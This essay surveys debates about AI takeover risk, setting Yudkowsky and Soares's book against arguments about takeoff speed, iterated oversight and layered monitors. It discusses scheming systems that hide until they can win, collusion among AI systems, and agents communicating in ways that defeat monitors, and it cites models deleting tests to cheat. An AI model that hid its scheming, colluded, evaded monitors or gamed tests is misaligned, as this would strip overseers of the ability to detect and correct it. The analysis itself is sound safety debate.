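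How much the world changes first depends on the speed of progress, and Christiano may now expect faster progress. A participant in a 2026 online discussion reported that Christiano gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research expressed a lot of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But concluding that everyone *will* die requires assuming either that superintelligence will arrive in such a world or that the differences won't matter. Shlegeris thinks the book relies on the second assumption with almost no defense of it. By the time superintelligence arrives, people may have had powerful AI for years, and researchers may be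 much more used to seeing AI systems cause unintended harm.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) makes a similar objection to the book's story about an AI called Sable. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developer does no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague that follows.

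Researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026, which allows a rough check of the story's assumptions. By then California required developers to report serious incidents, METR had examined the agents inside four companies, and OpenAI had traced an attack on another company to its own models. Kraus was right that the world would keep changing. But OpenAI had also missed warnings for weeks, and many organizations had left old security flaws unfixed. The story's assumptions about regulation look wrong, but its depiction of people overlooking obvious problems looks more accurate.

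### Many models and no decisive day

Barak expects a long sequence of models from several companies, each somewhat more capable than the last, with no single day on which everything changes. He thinks that as the models improve, the people using them will get better at defending themselves and at research on controlling AI, so each new model will face stronger opposition.

Barak also doubts that takeover is a single event. A hostile AI might control a company, a small country or the United States, and it isn't obvious which should count as takeover. He points out that a hostile regime already controls North Korea, and most countries tolerate it rather than risk a nuclear confrontation. So an AI could be too strong to remove from one place and still be far from controlling the world.

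Yudkowsky and Soares compared AI to Bob, a co-worker who serves as mock dictator of a town before getting a country to rule. Barak replied that there would be many Bobs, who would start as interns, go on to manage teams of other Bobs, and perhaps become real mayors and governors. He thinks it highly unlikely that all of them would appear perfectly helpful until the day they became dictators.

This gives people time only if failures grow steadily. Barak expects harm from AI to grow exponentially if alignment is going badly. Suppose the worst AI failure of one year kills one person and the toll grows tenfold each year. It would reach everyone alive in about ten years. If it grew a thousandfold each year, it would take little more than three. If systems learned to hold back until they could win, the toll might stay near zero and then jump.

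When another participant asked whether AI systems would ever be able to take over if they tried, Barak accepted much of what Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires. He expects society to come to depend on many AI models. If all of them suddenly acted maliciously at once, he wrote, they could do an arbitrary amount of damage, quite possibly including extinction.

Barak therefore accepts that people could eventually lose to AI systems acting as a group, but he doubts that the systems would do so without warning. His optimism depends on how independent rival AI systems are and on whether overseers notice bad tendencies early. Even if both go well, he thinks humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots."

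### Overseers who improve along with the system

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to the book, relies on only the narrowest comparison. It proposes that developers first build AI agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a person about a year. Those agents then build a successor that people can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. No system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, because the labor available for oversight grows as the systems become more capable.

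The one-year agents would have several ways to check a successor's two-year tasks. Many of them could grade one piece of work together, or they could set problems whose answers they already knew, such as forecasts of past events. The first agents also wouldn't need to be trustworthy enough to rule the world. The essay distinguishes between a system that could seize power and one that already holds it. To seize power, an agent would have to disobey instructions on a task much like those in its training, whereas an agent in charge of an army would face choices unlike any it had seen.

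The outcome depends on whether the risk falls from one generation to the next. If each of seven generations has a 10% chance of producing a successor that people can't trust, the chance that all seven successors are trustworthy is about 48%. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every step, that chance rises to 81%. The essay predicts the second pattern, because agents that mostly follow instructions would build successors that follow them more reliably. But an agent with a hidden flaw could pass it on in a form that is harder to find.

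A commenter objected that alignment research is unusually hard to check. A developer can see whether a model changed the tests to cheat on a programming task, but it is much harder to tell whether a change to an AI system makes it more obedient or better at evading oversight. The essay's author replied that a slightly weaker AI would do that checking, so people themselves would only have to align the first agents. Those agents would still have to be good enough at research to be useful, and the best AI judge in *Time to REFLECT* caught fewer than half of the errors in research agents' final reports.

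The 2026 discussion returned to the size of the step between models. One participant argued that methods used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only have to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then to the next model. Another replied that this leaves developers relying on each new system to do nothing drastic before they have updated their defenses. Short steps help only if developers stop to check after each one.

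### One AI system against a society

Katja Grace of AI Impacts gives a different reason for optimism in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She thinks people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations, whereas many arguments about AI risk start from the idea that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent. In her example, a Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. On this view, an AI system somewhat smarter than a person shouldn't be expected to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

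This is a good reply to anyone who expects one slightly superhuman system to gain power through its own inventions within weeks. It is weaker against Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies, which would be more like a society of their own. Grace accepts that many systems together could achieve a great deal, and guesses that they would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. But she adds that what they could do with these advantages would depend on how much access and authority people gave them.

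Grace also argues that "human level" is a moving target, because people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made art in late 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used AI. The right opponent for an advanced AI agent is therefore a person with the best AI tools available. This comparison suggests that the gap might be smaller, so people would lose control more slowly and have more chances to prevent it, though it doesn't show that they would win.

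Grace also lists reasons why an agent might still do better than a person with tools. There may be no tool that matches the agent, and the agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step. It can also use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate program. That smoothness hardly matters for one large decision, because getting out a calculator takes little time. It matters more in fast-changing strategic situations, and a takeover attempt would probably be one.

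| Argument | Opposition it assumes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All of humanity, whenever AI could defeat it | Lessons from weaker systems failing to carry over |
| Christiano | A world that earlier AI has transformed | Earlier AI helping people before it harms them |
| Shlegeris | People with experience of roughly human-level AI | A long enough period to use that experience |
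| Barak | Many AI models and the people who use them | Failures growing visibly, and models not acting together |
| *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* | Overseers slightly weaker than the system | Trustworthy first agents, and small steps afterward |
| Grace | A whole society with the best AI tools | AI agents not forming a stronger society of their own |

### The debate under "The Problem"

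In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, published the essay "The Problem". It claimed that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms people almost immediately. Greenblatt objected that in many fields this had taken years or hadn't happened yet. A defender of the essay's main point granted that chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human level to far superhuman, and that Go programs took about eight.

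Shlegeris thought this gap mattered because it changes what superintelligence would face. If roughly human-level AI existed for several years first, people would see how important AI was. They could study these systems, have them do safety research, and use them to guard against stronger ones. Shlegeris thought three years of this would make takeover about a third as likely, though he still put the overall risk at around 35%.

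A participant who had worked on the essay wasn't convinced that the extra years would help much. They were confident only that people would be doomed if superintelligence arrived tomorrow, and expected to stay confident of that for at least "a thousand tomorrows". A thousand days is less than three years, so the participant was comparing superintelligence with a world fairly like today's, and the claim has little bearing on a world with ten more years of AI-assisted defenses.

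Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress would make the critical difference. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, experience with it as a baby has to carry over to an adult that could burn the city down. Having 100 dragons with different owners doesn't help either, because the plan for controlling them as a group could also be wrong.

Shlegeris agreed that some risk would remain but disagreed that failure was likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. To show that a safety method will probably fail, one has to say what will be different about the new situation and why the method depends on it. In his view, the strongest reason to worry is that AI systems might be working against people, because whether anyone noticed a problem would then be closely tied to whether a takeover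 could succeed. If the systems weren't hostile, gaining the ability to take over would be a much smaller change.

Yudkowsky then gave an example in which 24 things change between the systems whose failures people can survive and those whose failures kill everyone. Twelve of the changes appear early, in weaker systems, and researchers notice them. Researchers anticipate another six and recreate them deliberately. Nobody anticipates the remaining six. If two-thirds of the solutions that worked in testing still work after these six changes, then a third fail, and in his example everyone dies.

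Another participant replied that safeguards needn't all work. If any one of several monitors can trigger a shutdown, a hostile system has to get past every one of them. Suppose each of six safeguards has an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the unforeseen changes. The chance of success is about 9% if people need all six to work, but about 99.9% if one is enough.

Real safety probably falls between these cases, because developers face several separate problems and can have more than one safeguard for each. With six problems and two independent safeguards for each, the chance that every problem has at least one working safeguard is 49%. With three for each, it is 80%. But one unforeseen change might defeat several safeguards at once. For example, if AI agents began to communicate in a way people couldn't read, every monitor that relied on reading their messages would fail.

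Shlegeris also doubted that so many things would change at once, since machine learning doesn't usually produce many large, abrupt changes. Yudkowsky's examples included AI systems becoming smarter than any person, becoming smarter than humanity as a whole, and writing their own successors. Another participant expected such changes to come one at a time if progress was gradual, but thought a coup might be an exception. Each AI system might join a coup only if it expected enough others to join, so a small shift could bring in many at once.

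Yudkowsky and Shlegeris disagreed partly about whether to count the problems researchers could find or only those they do find. Yudkowsky said Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests it couldn't pass. Shlegeris answered that people had predicted this kind of cheating for years, that better methods seemed to have reduced it, and that researchers could have found most other surprises in weaker models. Yudkowsky replied that only what people actually discover can save them. The July 2026 incident supports Yudkowsky on this point, because it grew out of another attempt to cheat on a test and an OpenAI team had seen the agents' message board weeks earlier.

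### The gap between hiding and taking over

Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky's argument blurs together two levels of capability: the level at which AI systems start plotting against people, and the level at which they could win. If they could win long before they started plotting, people would have very capable systems that weren't hostile and could help with alignment. If they started plotting long before they could win, researchers could study the problem while it was fairly harmless. The worst case is that the two levels are close together, and faster progress leaves people less time between them.

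Another participant replied that studying weaker systems may not be enough. The participant compared an AI system that could tell real opportunities from fake ones to a satellite that runs one program in testing and another at launch, so that its makers could test only the first. Shlegeris answered that developers could also improve their methods by practicing on systems too weak to tell the difference.

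Greenblatt's case from the exchange with Barak shows why this would be hard. In it, scheming systems can reliably hide at a much lower level of capability than they would need to take over. If the systems share goals, each is willing to wait for a successor to act.

The most useful systems to study would be just below *X*, and researchers would often fail to catch them. If a repair seemed to work, it might only have made the system slightly better at hiding. Developers might also have few different models to study, because training each one is expensive. They might have little time as well if AI was speeding up AI research. Greenblatt suggested creating schemers that don't share goals, since these would be more willing to take risks or accept deals. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest things to study, but still expected to learn something useful from current models,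 even if it was only that the problem gets worse with scale.

The level *X* depends on how good the overseers are, while the level *Y* depends on the strength of all the obstacles to a takeover. Better monitoring raises *X*. Air filters and secure software raise *Y*, which delays a takeover but lengthens the period in which systems could be hiding.

Suppose that *Y* is three doublings above *X* and capability doubles every four months. Systems could then hide scheming for a year before they could take over. Raising *Y* by one doubling would extend this to 16 months, while raising *X* by two doublings would cut it to four. If better monitoring raised *X* above *Y*, overseers could still detect scheming in the first systems able to take over. Stronger defenses are still worth having because they give researchers more time to improve monitoring.

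### Arguments that switch comparison midway

Some arguments start with one comparison class and end with another. Pessimistic arguments that do this usually switch from outwitting overseers to defeating everyone. In the book's story, Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights, gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories. Each step involves a different opponent, so Sable's success against its developer is little evidence that it would succeed against the rest. Kraus points out that people could strengthen the barriers separately, for instance by taking warning signs more seriously or improving security at the laboratories.

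Anyone who takes Yudkowsky's example of Claude Sonnet deleting tests as evidence that a takeover would succeed makes the same jump. The example does show that training has failed to remove a fault, but to get from there to the defeat of humanity, they would have to explain how the system would gain power over people who weren't checking its code. Cotra offers one such explanation, in which a system goes from a hidden deployment to control of later models and armies. The later steps may be wrong, but Cotra does identify who would be in the system's way.

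Optimists tend to switch from assuming a strong society to assuming reliable oversight. Kraus suggests that a superintelligence might struggle against billions of people and perhaps billions of highly competent AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it might not need to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. That may be true, but the argument now depends on the original question of whether developers can make AI agents trustworthy, rather than on how many agents there are. Buterin's defenses raise the same question if AI systems develop them.

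Greenblatt made this condition explicit in the debate under "The Problem". He imagined a company whose AI systems outperform top human researchers and are almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants. The systems do three million years' worth of human work each year, at about 50 times human speed, and the company devotes 20% of that work to safety. In two months, the safety work would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 top experts. He thought things would probably be fine from there, unless AI progress was very fast or alignment very hard.

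The participant who had worked on the essay objected that this assumes the hardest part, getting aligned systems to begin with. Greenblatt replied that it would still be notable if people only had to align systems of roughly human ability and could leave the rest to them. He estimated about a 40% chance that systems at this level would scheme if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

Whether people can defeat a hostile AI can depend heavily on whether their own AI systems are loyal. Suppose they win 95% of the time if those systems are loyal, but only 10% of the time if they aren't. If the chance of scheming is 40% and every system that doesn't scheme is loyal, which is a generous assumption, people win 61% of the time overall. Better defenses that raised the 95% to 99% would bring the total to only 63%, while better alignment that raised the chance of loyalty from 60% to 90% would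 bring it to about 87%.
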